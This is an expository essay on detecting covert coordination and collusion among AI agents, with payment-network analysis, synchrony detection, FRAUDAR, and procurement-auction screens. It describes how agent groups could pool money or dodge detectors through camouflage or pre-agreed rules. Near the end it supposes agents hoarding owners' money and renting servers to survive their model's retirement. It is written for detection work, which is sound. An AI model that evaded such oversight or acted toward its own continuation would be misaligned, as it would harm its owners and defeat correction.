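Trades can move money between accounts without a payment that looks like a transfer. In one cluster, two wallets bought opposite sides of a bet on a baseball game and held them until the result. One made roughly $15,000 and the other lost the same amount. The cluster's 514 wallets gained only $1,347 in total, but the average wallet gained or lost about $17,000. A group of agents could pool money this way if its members lost bets to a chosen holder or sold it assets below market value.

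### Why pooling is less visible than wash trading

Sirolly and colleagues' procedure depends on colluders dealing mainly with one another, but a delegated agent that diverts a little money does most of its business with honest parties. If the agent spends $5,000 a month and sends $250 of it to a collector, the collector accounts for 5% of the agent's volume. Even if the collector scored 1, it would add at most 0.025 to the agent's score.

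Collectors are easier to detect because they may deal only with members, other collectors and the holder. An investigator could adapt the procedure by giving a high initial score to accounts that quickly pass on most of what they receive. Sirolly and colleagues designed their initial score to be replaceable but did not test it on pooling. The investigator could then list everyone who paid a detected collector.

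That list is less useful if the collector has other customers. If 100 members pay an account that sells nothing, everyone on the list belongs to the group. If the collector also sells data to 900 honest customers, precision falls to 10%. A controller would have to run a real business to hide the members this way, but that business could also earn money.

### Project Hertha

A different approach is to train a model on past schemes to learn which combinations of payments are suspicious. *Project Hertha* (2025), from the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), summarises the results of a large experiment of this kind. The BIS, which serves central banks, ran it with the Bank of England to find out whether the operator of a payment system, which sees payments between all banks, could help each bank find criminal accounts among its own customers.

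There was no suitable set of real payments with the criminal accounts labelled, so the project trained AI models on anonymised bank records. It used the models to generate 1.8 million accounts and 308 million payments over a year, spread across eight artificial banks. The team then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes that it had designed from published research and experts' advice, according to the full report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*.

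The schemes were of ten types: two fan-ins, two stacks (in which money passes through successive layers of accounts), one each of gather-scatter, scatter-gather, fan-out and cycle, one random pattern, and one with no network pattern. Criminal activity involved 1% of accounts and 0.04% of payments. That 1% works out at about nine accounts per scheme, so the typical simulated group was far smaller than 2,000.

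Each bank had its own customers' identities and records of all their activity, including cash. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment in its network, with pseudonyms for the sender and recipient. The team trained models on seven of the ten types of scheme, using the first nine months of data, and tested them on the last three months. It left the other three types out of the training data to see how the models would handle unfamiliar schemes.

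Each model flagged the 1% of accounts that it rated most suspicious. The table shows the share of illicit accounts it found:

| Schemes | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Types not in the training data | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

These figures also roughly measure precision, because the models flagged about as many accounts as there were illicit ones. Even with both sources of data, about half of the flagged accounts were innocent. Flagging fewer accounts greatly reduced the share that were innocent. When the payment system flagged only its 500 most suspicious accounts, 5% were innocent.

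On its own, the payment system did worse than the banks, but it found some accounts that they missed. The two worked best together when banks used the payment system's risk score as an input to their own models, which learned from earlier cases when to rely on it. The BIS Innovation Hub calculated that this found 12% more illicit accounts than the banks found alone, and 26% more for unfamiliar schemes. The gains were largest for schemes involving many accounts at different banks, including gather-scatter, fan-out and one of the fan-in types.

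Most of these results come from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The team also tried UniTTab, a neural network built for tables of transactions. With only the payment system's data, it raised average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) on unfamiliar schemes from XGBoost's 0.10 to 0.23. That score is still low, but the improvement suggests that more capable models can find patterns in payments that simpler ones miss.

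Unsupervised detection found only 6% of illicit accounts in the payment system's data, compared with 39% for supervised detection. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts it flagged were innocent, because many honest customers also behave unusually. The report cites estimates that many banks' existing alerts have a similar error rate, up to 95%.

If unsupervised detection did equally well on the running example, an investigator who flagged 10,000 of the million accounts would find about 120 of the 2,000 members and wrongly flag about 9,880 honest accounts.

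### How far Hertha's results apply to agents

The supervised results are more encouraging, but they may not carry over to agents that pool money, because every type of simulated scheme had warning signs in individual accounts. Some accounts received large cash deposits or made withdrawals abroad. Others were new, changed their behaviour abruptly, or moved money on unusually fast. A delegated agent that sends $250 to a plausible supplier need not show any of these signs.

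The same signs may explain part of the success on unfamiliar schemes. One type left out of training was a stack, but the training data contained another stack. The unfamiliar cycle involved several similar payments in opposite directions, which were also a warning sign in two of the training types. A model could therefore have recognised familiar features in a new arrangement. That is useful against criminals who vary an old method, but it gives little reason to expect the model to detect a group with none of these features.

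Hertha also left out business accounts and payments between businesses. This is a serious gap for detecting agents, because many agents will buy and sell for companies. A company may have thousands of customers and dozens of suppliers, so fan-in and fan-out are normal for it. A model trained only on consumer accounts might flag every shop, while training on business accounts might cause a model to miss collectors that resemble shops.

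The largest obstacle is still the lack of confirmed cases to train on. The report suggests starting with unsupervised detection and adding labels as investigators confirm cases, or generating artificial examples with experts' help. Researchers could generate these examples by having AI agents pool money in a simulated economy. A model trained on them would learn the methods its designers or their agents had thought of, but real groups might use others.

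Confirmed cases would also be incomplete. Hertha's team knew every illicit account in its simulation, but Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimates that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit money. Real training data would probably label many undiscovered criminals as honest, so a model could learn to overlook accounts like theirs.

One confirmed member could still lead investigators to the others. The report proposes, but does not test, tracing payments outward from an account known to be illicit. In the layered example, a member's payments lead to a collector that nine other members also pay. Following the money from there up to the holder, and back down through the other collectors, would reach all 2,000 members. If the accounts are at different banks, investigators would need records from every bank or from the payment system.

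### Agents that run mule accounts

Money launderers often use mule accounts, whose holders let someone else move illicit money through them. Running many of these accounts requires recruiting the holders and coordinating the transfers, and AI agents could do much of that work.

*Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* is a "horizon scan" of current and potential developments by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. According to Business Standard's paraphrase of the report, agentic AI can operate millions of mule accounts. The International Compliance Association's *AI threats on the horizon*, which also discusses the FATF's advice, adds that agents can automate recruiting mules and make very small payments into the mules' accounts.

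The figure of millions refers to what agents might be able to do, not to accounts anyone has found. Ordinary software can easily send instructions to a million accounts, but obtaining that many accounts is harder where banks verify each customer. Delegated agents avoid this difficulty because their principals have already passed the checks and given them access to an account. A group of these agents could act as money mules without recruiting anyone, and the account holders might not know.

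If agents make intermediate accounts cheaper to run, launderers will be able to use more layers and smaller payments. Warning signs in individual accounts would become rarer, and detection would depend more on adding up money across accounts. Payment systems would be better placed than individual banks to do this, but only while the money stays where they can track it.

### Groups that never transfer funds

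All of these methods work only if money moves between members or to a common holder, so they would miss 2,000 agents that coordinate while each keeps its own $250 a month.

If the agents all bought the same scarce asset on an open market, each would pay whoever was selling it and hold its purchase in its own principal's name. Together they could control a large share of the supply even though every payment went to an unrelated seller for something of real value.

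They might instead all rent computing power from the same company and use it to run parts of one project. This would produce a fan-in, but a popular provider might have 200,000 customers among the million accounts, and only 1% of those customers would belong to the group. The provider would receive $500,000 a month for an ordinary service, and tracing the money further would lead to its staff, suppliers and shareholders.

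## Similar timing and behaviour, with and without coordination

A group that keeps its money in separate accounts may still be detectable if its members act at the same times or make the same choices. Researchers have looked for such patterns on social media for years, because accounts that promote something together rarely need to pay one another. Many agents run on the same model and may behave alike without any contact, which is less of a problem with people.

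### How synchrony detection works

An early system was CopyCatch, which Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, developed to find fraudulent Likes on Facebook. It used only the links between users and Pages and the time of each Like, and looked for users who liked the same Pages in lockstep. SynchroTrap, from 2014, matched users' actions within time windows. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, showed that SynchroTrap and several similar methods are special cases of one procedure:

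1. Record what each account did and when. The analyst picks a trace that independent accounts would be unlikely to share, such as the half-hours in which an account was active, and drops accounts with too few actions to judge.
2. Link each account to its traces, giving less weight to traces that many accounts share.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 0 if two accounts share no traces and 1 if their weighted traces are in the same proportions.
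4. Keep only the pairs that are too similar for chance to be a likely explanation.
5. Group the accounts that the remaining links connect.

Pacheco and colleagues used this method to look for "pump and dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it. They took tweets about 25 cryptocurrencies from 887,239 accounts, kept accounts with at least eight messages, divided time into half-hour intervals, and kept the most similar 0.5% of pairs of accounts. Several of the resulting clusters seemed to be promoting particular coins. Precision was low when they checked accounts by hand, mostly because the data included many tweets unrelated to cryptocurrency. Many of those tweets came from spam or coordinated advertising, so the method had found coordination other than the pump and dump schemes they were looking for.

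Longer time windows produce more accidental matches, while shorter ones miss accounts that are only loosely synchronised. Fixed windows also separate actions at 10:29 and 10:31 if one ends at 10:30. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) explains that other methods avoid this by linking two accounts only if they share the same web address within a set time of each other.

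### How much similarity chance would produce

Suppose each of a million agents is active in 20 of the 1,440 half-hours in a month. Two independent agents would share 0.3 half-hours on average, but a million agents form 500 billion pairs, and about 54,000 of those would share six or more by chance alone. Six shared half-hours are therefore not conclusive evidence of coordination. If the analyst requires at least nine, chance would produce only about 0.2 such pairs.

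This assumes that agents are equally likely to act at any time of day. If they all acted during the same eight hours, chance would produce about 3,200 pairs with nine or more shared half-hours. An analyst who ignored working hours would report these pairs as suspicious even if no agents were coordinating.

Keeping a fixed percentage of the most similar pairs does not solve this, because some pairs will be the most similar even if nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues suggest shuffling the links between accounts and traces many times to see how much similarity arises by chance. If the shuffling preserves each account's activity and the total activity in each half-hour, it accounts for shared working hours.

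It would not allow for a cause that affects only some of the accounts. In another case study, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that posted identical sequences of five or more hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster in one day's data had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted to the president on its users' behalf after gun deaths. The accounts were not independent, but their owners may have had nothing in common except the app. Delegated agents that run on the same software could form a similar cluster.

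### What it costs a group to stay hidden

Group members can look less alike by adding unrelated activity, which fraud researchers call camouflage. If an agent buys from the group's 50 chosen sellers and also from 200 others, the shared purchases make up less of its record and its cosine similarity to other members falls.

Hooi, Song and colleagues, in *FRAUDAR*, designed a search that this kind of camouflage does not affect. It works on links between users and objects, such as reviewers and products, or agents and sellers. The score of a set S of users and objects is

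g(S) = (total weight of the links inside S) / (number of users and objects in S).

A link to an object with d links in total has weight 1/log(d + 5), so links to popular objects count for less. Purchases from sellers outside S do not change the score of S.

FRAUDAR starts with all users and objects. It repeatedly removes the user or object whose removal loses the least weight, then returns the highest-scoring set found along the way. Finding the densest group of a fixed size is intractable, but FRAUDAR allows groups of any size and returns an approximate answer, which Hooi and colleagues proved scores at least half the maximum.

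In a test on a 2009 copy of Twitter with 41.7 million accounts and 1.47 billion follows, the method returned 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links between them. Reviewers checking samples blind classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended. The rate was 12% among random accounts and 25% among accounts with similar numbers of followers.

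The proof also limits how much a hidden group can do. No set can score more than twice as high as the one FRAUDAR returned, so a group with m members and n targets can have at most

2(m + n) × g × log(m/λ + 5)

links, where g is the returned score and λ is the smallest share of any target's links that come from the group. On data from TripAdvisor, 50 fake accounts that reviewed between 100 and 1,000 products would have to make fewer than 2% of the possible reviews to stay below the limit.

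Suppose a group of 2,000 agents tries to favour the same 50 sellers, g is 1, and the group accounts for at least half of each seller's customers. The limit is then about 34,000 links, or 17 sellers per agent. The group would need 100,000 links for every agent to use all 50 sellers, and about 5,300 agents to spread that many links thinly enough.

The limit on links does not constrain a group whose members have few targets in common. If each of the 2,000 agents pays one holder, the group has only 2,000 links, far below the limit, whether each payment is $250 or $25,000. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) gives an example from the Chinese social network Weibo, where 3 million fake accounts followed 20 others. The group's density was close to that of legitimate accounts. The same paper found that FRAUDAR does poorly when fraudsters reduce their synchrony.

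Honest accounts that behave alike also raise the limit. Hooi and colleagues found that the densest ordinary blocks in a network largely determine how much fraud can go undetected. If 10,000 agents on one model all bought from the same 50 sellers, and those sellers had no other customers, this honest block would score about 5.4. With g at 5.4 instead of 1, the limit in the earlier example would rise to over 180,000 links, and the group of 2,000 could use all 50 of its chosen sellers.

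### Coordination among simulated agents

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how language-model agents coordinate when nobody tells them how. The University of Southern California publicised the study in March 2026, and Ballon (2026) reported in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the researchers had since repeated it with 500 agents and found consistent results.

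The original simulation had 50 agents on a network modelled on X. Ten were operators with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and 40 were ordinary users. In one version the operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they periodically proposed tactics, which another agent combined into a joint strategy. Orlando and colleagues ran each version three times and measured how similar the agents' reposts and original posts were, using cosine similarity:

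| | Ordinary agents | Operators, goal only | Operators, teammates known | Operators, joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of what they reposted | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of the text they wrote | 0.61–0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The researchers emphasise that operators coordinated almost as closely when they knew their teammates as when they planned together. This holds for how densely they interacted, since 89% of the possible links between operators existed in both cases, compared with 74% when they knew only the goal. It is less true of reposts, where knowing teammates produced under half of the total increase.

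The column for operators with only a goal matters more for detection. About 70% of the gap in repost similarity between ordinary agents and fully coordinated operators was already present when the operators did not know who their teammates were. An analyst who saw a similarity of 0.28 could easily conclude that the agents were planning together when they only shared instructions.

These operators could see one another's posts, and 82% of their reposts were of other operators' content, so they were not completely isolated. The ordinary agents were also a poor comparison group, since they had varied profiles and half of them opposed the campaign's politics. A better comparison group would be ten agents with the operators' instructions, each placed in a separate copy of the network. That would show how much of the similarity came from the instructions and how much from seeing one another's posts.

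According to Ballon, the researchers advise platforms to look at how accounts behave together, for example whether they share the same content or quickly reinforce one another. The experiment supports using this to find accounts worth investigating. But it measured similarity and did not test a detector, so it gives no precision or recall figures.

### Similar choices by different models

Agents built on different models also make similar choices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree because they are both right, so the study counted only questions that both models got wrong.

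On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. The questions may explain part of this agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

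Sharing a developer raised agreement only slightly, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjusting for factors such as accuracy. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if they had different developers and architectures. An investigator cannot assume that agents are independent just because they run on different companies' models, and the problem may get worse as models improve.

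Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the firms would have chosen the same model by chance. None communicated with any other, but to a rejected applicant the result would look much like a blacklist.

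Neither experiment involved trading. How closely agents' trades would match depends on their instructions, their owners' existing holdings and the prices they see, and these may vary more than the wording of a test question.

### Ten thousand agents and the same news

Suppose 10,000 agents manage small portfolios for separate owners, and a central bank announces a change in interest rates. In an ordinary half-hour, 1% of the agents sell shares. In the half-hour after the announcement, each of the 4,000 agents that use the most popular model has a 70% chance of selling, and each of the other 6,000 has a 20% chance. About 4,000 agents sell instead of the usual 100. Under any test that assumes the accounts act independently, this increase would be too large to attribute to chance.

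Repeated announcements make the false alarm worse. After 12 such announcements, two agents on the popular model would have sold together 5.9 times on average, even if each decided independently. An analyst who linked every pair with at least five shared sales would link 79% of the pairs on that model, and clustering would then combine thousands of unconnected agents into one apparent conspiracy.

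Now suppose that 200 of the 4,000 agents are coordinating. Before each announcement they agree whether to sell, and they choose to sell 70% of the time. Each member's record looks like that of any other agent on the model. Two members share 8.4 sales on average, well above the analyst's threshold of five, but most other pairs on the model pass that threshold too, so it doesn't separate the group from the rest of the large cluster.

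But comparing agents only with others on the same model removes the false alarm and makes the real group easy to find. If the group sold after eight announcements and held after four, all 200 members have the same record. Fewer than two of the other 3,800 agents on the model would be expected to match it by chance.

This works only if the popular model's agents decide independently once we account for the model and the news. If 200 owners had downloaded the same trading instructions, and the model always gave the same answer to the same input, their agents would also have identical records. Unless the analyst knew each agent's instructions as well as its model, the shared instructions would look like an agreement between agents.

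### Tests that could separate coordination from a common cause

An investigator who can run the same model as the suspected agents can measure common-cause correlation by giving isolated copies the agents' instructions, holdings and news, then recording how often the copies make the same choice. A common cause is enough to explain the pattern if the copies match as closely as the agents do, but something else must connect the agents if they match much more closely than the copies.

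The comparison is reliable only if the copies closely match the suspected agents' models and inputs, but an investigator may not know which version of a model each agent used or what its owner told it. If the copies lack an input that the suspects shared, they will vary too much and make the suspects look coordinated. If the copies receive something that came from the group itself, such as a message from another member, that input could make them behave alike and hide real coordination. Replaying an agent's decision with messages from a supposed partner and from an outsider addresses this second problem, but it requires access to the messages.

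Changing something for one agent can provide stronger evidence, because agents with no connection to it should not react. For example, a trading platform might send news to one suspected member of a group five minutes late. Only that agent trades later if the agents are independent, but the others do too if they wait for it.

Suppose the trading times of individual agents have a standard deviation of ten minutes. The platform compares the average trading time of the other 199 members of a suspected group with that of 1,000 outsiders using the same model on the same day. If the members wait the full five minutes, the two averages would differ by about 6.4 standard errors after one trial. If they wait only half a minute on average, the difference would take about 39 trials to reach 4 standard errors. The outsiders are measured on the same day because a busy market or a slow model could delay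 everyone.

The platform should choose at random which agent to delay, and test the group on new data, not on the trades that made the group look suspicious. The delayed agent's trades also have to be too small to move the price. Otherwise, unrelated agents would respond to the price change, and the platform would mistake an ordinary market reaction for coordination.

The same approach works with information. A seller could offer one agent a private discount on an item it does not usually buy. If the agent's suspected partners start buying that item without having received the offer, they probably learned about it from the agent or from a shared controller.

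Neither kind of test can rule out coordination. Members that agreed on a schedule months ago, or that each follow a fixed rule, would have no reason to respond to a delay. A group could also coordinate rarely and ignore small changes. Delaying customers' trades may also cost them money, so a platform would probably need their consent or legal authority to do it.

### The Moltbook shutdown

Outages can serve as natural experiments when nobody can run a deliberate one. In early 2026, a security breach forced Moltbook, the social network for agents, offline for almost three days. Every agent lost its login credentials, and owners had to reconnect their agents when the site returned on 3 February.

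In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the shutdown to test a way to distinguish agents that post on their own from agents that people prompt. Most Moltbook agents use software that wakes them on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person's prompts would make the intervals less regular. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

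Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times and could be classified. By this measure, 15% were autonomous, 55% were under human influence, and 30% were in between. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He concludes that agents run by people came back first, which would support the method.

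The evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper compares the 87.7% among early returners with 36.9%, but it gives 55% for all classified agents. Compared with 55%, the excess among early returners would be 33 percentage points, not 51. The 36.9% is close to the 36.8% in Li's version from five days earlier, which used a shorter period and included agents with as few as three posts. The 87.7% is identical in both versions although the classification had changed, so Li may not have recalculated it.

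Li also gives a second account of the restart that conflicts with the first. From 3 to 6 February, 47.9% of active agents looked autonomous, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. Li attributes the rise to autonomous agents resuming without needing their owners, but he says elsewhere that every agent had to be reconnected.

The shutdown may have distorted the measure. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the times he states are about 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, 20 times before the shutdown and 40 times after, a single 68-hour gap would raise its coefficient of variation from 0 to about 1.6. Li's method would then class the agent as under human influence, despite its regular schedule. He describes removing intervals shorter than a second but does not mention removing the gap left by the shutdown. If he left it in, any agent active both before and after the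 shutdown would tend to look irregular, which could explain much of the result even if there was no difference in who was prompting the agents.

Even a sound version of this test would not show whether agents coordinate, because agents that people prompt can be independent of one another and autonomous agents can belong to a group. Regular timing itself has a common cause, since the agents inherit their cycle from shared software.

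Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in his initial sample, almost all on 5 February. On 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, so a search for similar wording would have missed them. Li attributes the timing to a single operator, although he acknowledges that the varied text could mean there were several. The timing could also arise without coordination, since unrelated bots that all reply to new posts would often comment close together. Comparing the gaps with those between other fast commenters would help distinguish these explanations.

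The restart could also have provided a better test of coordination. Owners reconnected their agents at different times, so members of a group would have returned one by one. An investigator could have checked whether a suspected agent behaved differently while its supposed partners were missing, and changed again when they returned. The investigator could have identified the general effects of the restart by observing unrelated agents on the same model whose partners were not missing.

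### When shared goals are enough

A pattern with a common cause can still be harmful. Suppose imperfect training leaves a model inclined to hold money back for its own later use, and 2,000 owners rely on it. Their agents could set aside $6 million a year without communicating. Isolated copies would do the same, so an investigator who compared the owners' agents with matched agents would correctly conclude that they had not communicated, and might then wrongly close the case.

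Whether these agents are acting together depends on how they would use the money. If each only keeps a reserve, the owners lose access to some of their funds, though nobody gains a large reserve. But suppose the developer announces that it will retire the model, and each agent independently decides to rent a server to keep a copy running. The agents would then be using their separate reserves for the same purpose, just as if they had planned it.

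The agents might not all choose the same server company. Without communication, they have to settle on the same choice by reasoning alike, and Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often they might do so. If two randomly chosen agents make the same choice 42% of the time, at least 42% of all the agents must be making the most popular choice, which would be 840 or more out of 2,000. Copies of one model would probably agree more often. But tasks that need different agents to do different things, such as deciding which of them should buy first, would be much harder without contact.

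This kind of group is also easier to investigate in one respect, because every copy has the tendency. In the running example, an analyst needed 64 months of records to identify half the members with few false alarms. A developer could get equally strong evidence about the model from 64 independent runs in similar simulated accounts. But this test would miss a model that holds money back only when it believes the account is real.

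The right remedy also depends on the cause. If the agents acted alike because they run on the same model, and never exchanged messages, blocking messages between them would do nothing. Freezing the 2,000 accounts would punish the owners and leave the same tendency in every agent that runs on the model. The developer would have to correct or withdraw the model.

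## Testing market outcomes for collusion

A shared model can make agents behave alike, so similarity alone is weak evidence that they are coordinating. Economists who study cartels, which are groups of firms that agree not to compete, often ask instead whether a firm acting only for itself would have made a particular bid. A cartel might choose the winner of a contract in advance and have its other members submit higher bids that each look plausible.

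A collusion screen is a statistical test for prices, bids or allocations that competition would be unlikely to produce. It can work without a suspicious account, a payment between members or an intercepted message, but only if the group has affected a market.

### Bids that are too close together

The simplest screens measure how much bids vary. Suppose four firms bid $100,000, $108,000, $115,000 and $121,000 for a contract. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) is 8.2%. If the bids were $100,000, $101,000, $102,000 and $103,000, it would be 1.3%.

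The similar bids in the second set deserve a closer look because independent firms usually have different costs and make different guesses about their rivals. A cartel's designated losers only have to bid more than the designated winner, so they may add just a little to its bid. But firms that buy materials from the same supplier could also arrive at similar bids, as could four agents that use the same model to estimate the cost. The wider spread in the other set doesn't prove competition either, since a cartel could have chosen those four bids to look natural.

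Chassang and Kawai (2025) explain in *Collusion in Public Procurement* that screens often fail to justify an investigation because competition could also produce the flagged patterns. Their stronger tests look for bids that make little sense for any independent firm, or compare a suspected group with similar groups.

### Testing whole groups in Italian auctions

In some auctions, honest bids are closer together than rigged ones. Between 2000 and 2010, Italian local governments awarded many roadwork contracts through average-bid auctions, which are meant to exclude bids that are too cheap to be credible. Each firm offers a discount on a maximum price, called the reserve price. The winner is chosen as follows:

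1. The buyer sets aside the highest 10% and lowest 10% of the discounts and averages the rest.
2. It averages those remaining discounts that are above the first average.
3. The highest discount below this second average wins.

If 50 firms offered discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%, the two averages would be 25.5% and 35.5%, and the firm offering 35% would win.

A group can manipulate these averages. Suppose 43 independent firms offer between 17% and 18%, and the group controls the other seven bids. One member offers 18.1% and six offer 56%. The buyer sets aside five of the six extreme bids, but the sixth raises the first average to at least 18%. The second average is then far above 18.1%, and no other bid falls between them, so the member that offered 18.1% wins.

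*Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) presents two tests for this kind of coordination. The tests were validated on 276 auctions in Turin. A court found that eight cartels with 95 firms had rigged these auctions. The evidence included confessions and intercepted phone calls, so the list of cartel members was unusually reliable.

The participation test checks whether a group's members enter the same auctions more often than randomly drawn groups of firms with similar capital, legal qualifications and distance from the work. In one cartel of 19 firms, up to 16 entered the same auction, while comparison groups almost never had more than ten members in one auction. The cartel was also less likely than those groups to enter with only two, three or four members, which makes sense if so few bids could not move the average. All eight cartels showed signs of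 coordinated entry.

The bid test checks whether a group moves the average. It removes the group's bids from an auction, recalculates the first average, and ranks the result against the averages obtained by removing each comparison group instead. A very low rank means the group was pulling the average up, and a very high rank means it was pulling the average down.

The test then combines several auctions by adding up each rank's distance from the nearer end of the scale. A group at the 3rd percentile in one auction and the 96th in another would score 3 + 4 = 7, while an ordinary group would score about 50 on average. Because the comparison groups must have bid in all the same auctions, the test partly controls for firms' costs even without data on them.

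The bid test detected six of the eight cartels. When it combined eight auctions and used comparison firms with similar characteristics, the median p-value (the probability of a score this extreme without unusual coordination) was between 0.01 and 0.07 for those six. These medians come from overlapping sets of auctions, so they are weaker evidence than the same values from independent tests.

One of the two cartels that escaped detection had rarely coordinated its bids, and the court gave it a lighter penalty. The other had 19 firms, of which only five ever won. Its other members made extreme bids, but each took part only occasionally. The researchers tested the four members that most often bid together, which turned out to be designated winners with ordinary-looking bids. A test can therefore miss a colluding group if it examines the wrong members.

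### Finding the groups to test

Conley and Decarolis also tried to form groups without using the court's list. They estimated how well shared staff, subcontracts, joint bids and location predicted that two firms belonged to the same cartel, then clustered firms using those predictions. This produced 14 clusters in the Turin data. Six contained at least three members of one cartel, and five of those six were flagged by at least one of the two tests. Neither test flagged any of the five clusters with no cartel members.

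Of the 69 firms in the flagged clusters, 39 were on the court's list, which gives a precision of 57% and a recall of 41%. Some of the other 30 firms may have colluded without the police finding out, so the true precision may be higher. But the researchers had fitted their predictions to these same cartels, so the method could do worse elsewhere.

They then applied it to 802 auctions held in northern Italy between 2005 and 2010, for which nobody had a list of cartels. Of 49 clusters large enough to test, the participation test flagged 42, and the bid test flagged five of those 42. This suggests that joint entry is a much less specific sign of collusion than bidding patterns, although the bid test might also have missed some colluding groups.

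This method is probably the closest precedent for testing groups of agents, because it compares a group of participants with similar groups. An investigator could draw comparison groups from agents with the same model and similar instructions, which would remove much of the correlation that comes from common causes. Choosing which groups to test would be harder. The Italian firms had business links that suggested likely groups, and the method did poorly when the researchers grouped firms only by which auctions they entered. If agents have unrelated owners, an investigator may have nothing else to group them by.

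A positive result also doesn't show that coordination harmed the buyer. If every firm in these Italian auctions could make only one bid and none coordinated, no firm would offer a discount in equilibrium. The groups competed to manipulate the average, which helped produce winning discounts that averaged 13.4%, or about €42,000 per contract. Local governments therefore paid less, although independent firms were worse off.

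### Who wins when firms bid again

*Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) presents a test for collusion that needs only bid data. The study covers about 42,000 construction auctions held by Japan's national government. The lowest bid wins if it is below a secret reserve price. Otherwise, the buyer announces the lowest bid but not who made it, and the same firms usually bid again about 30 minutes later.

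An earlier version of the paper, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014), gives detailed results for these second rounds. In auctions with at least five bidders, the firm with the lowest first bid was also lowest in the second round 96.7% of the time. That could happen without collusion if one firm had much lower costs, so the paper also examines auctions where the two lowest first bids differed by less than 1% of the reserve price. Under competition, luck should largely determine which of two such firms bids lower, so their order should often change when they bid again.

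The second-lowest firm overtook the lowest in only 2.6% of 2,160 such auctions. By contrast, when the second- and third-lowest bids were equally close, the third-lowest firm overtook the second-lowest in 49.0% of 5,218 auctions.

The second-lowest firm also had an information advantage. After the buyer announced the lowest bid, that firm knew it had lost narrowly, while the lowest bidder didn't know that anyone was close. If the firms were competing, the second-lowest firm should therefore have won the rebid at least half the time.

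Thin profit margins don't seem to explain why the second-lowest firms didn't bid less. Kawai and Nakabayashi looked at auctions where the second-lowest firm cut its bid by at least 10% in a third round. Those firms could evidently have bid less in the second round, yet they still almost never overtook the leader. Their losing bids were often only slightly higher than the winning one, which suggests they knew what the leader would bid.

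Court records describe how one cartel kept its designated winner the lowest bidder among its members in the second round. For contracts worth between 100 million and 500 million yen, the winner's second bid had to be below 97% of its first, and the other members had to stay above that level. Having agreed on this rule in advance, members could work out the threshold from the buyer's announcement without contacting one another between rounds. Agents could follow a similar rule, which would leave no messages to find at the time of the auction.

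The same pattern appeared in bids from four cartels that Japan's competition authority had prosecuted, although the main comparison included 15 or fewer auctions for each of three of them. It also persisted in the few auctions after the authority said the cartels had stopped. Kawai and Nakabayashi think that some members continued to collude. The 97% rule still fitted one cartel's later bids, which supports their view, but there were only six later auctions for the other three cartels combined.

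In the published version, more than 1,000 firms bid in ways inconsistent with competition. They won about 15,000 contracts, or 37% of the total. The 2014 version put the number at about 7,600, so the estimated extent of collusion seems to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

### Winning bids with no close competitors

Chassang and Kawai describe another test, developed with Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner, that looks for missing bids. In Japanese procurement data, they found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one. A cartel might leave this gap so that the designated winner doesn't lose by accident.

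A firm acting alone would have reason to close a gap between its winning bids and the next-lowest bids. Suppose a firm's costs are $90,000 per contract and it bids $95,000 in 100 auctions, winning 20. Its profit is $100,000. If no rival bids between $95,000 and $96,000, it could bid $96,000, win the same 20 contracts and make $120,000. The lower bid would be more profitable only if bidding $96,000 lost the firm at least four of those contracts.

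If a firm could raise its bids without losing any contracts, doing so would increase its profit whatever its costs were. In real data, higher bids would usually lose a few contracts, so whether they would increase profit depends on the firm's costs. The researchers therefore calculate the smallest share of auctions that must have been uncompetitive to explain the bids, allowing for any costs and any information the firms might have had. This lets an investigator put a lower bound on collusion without knowing each firm's costs.

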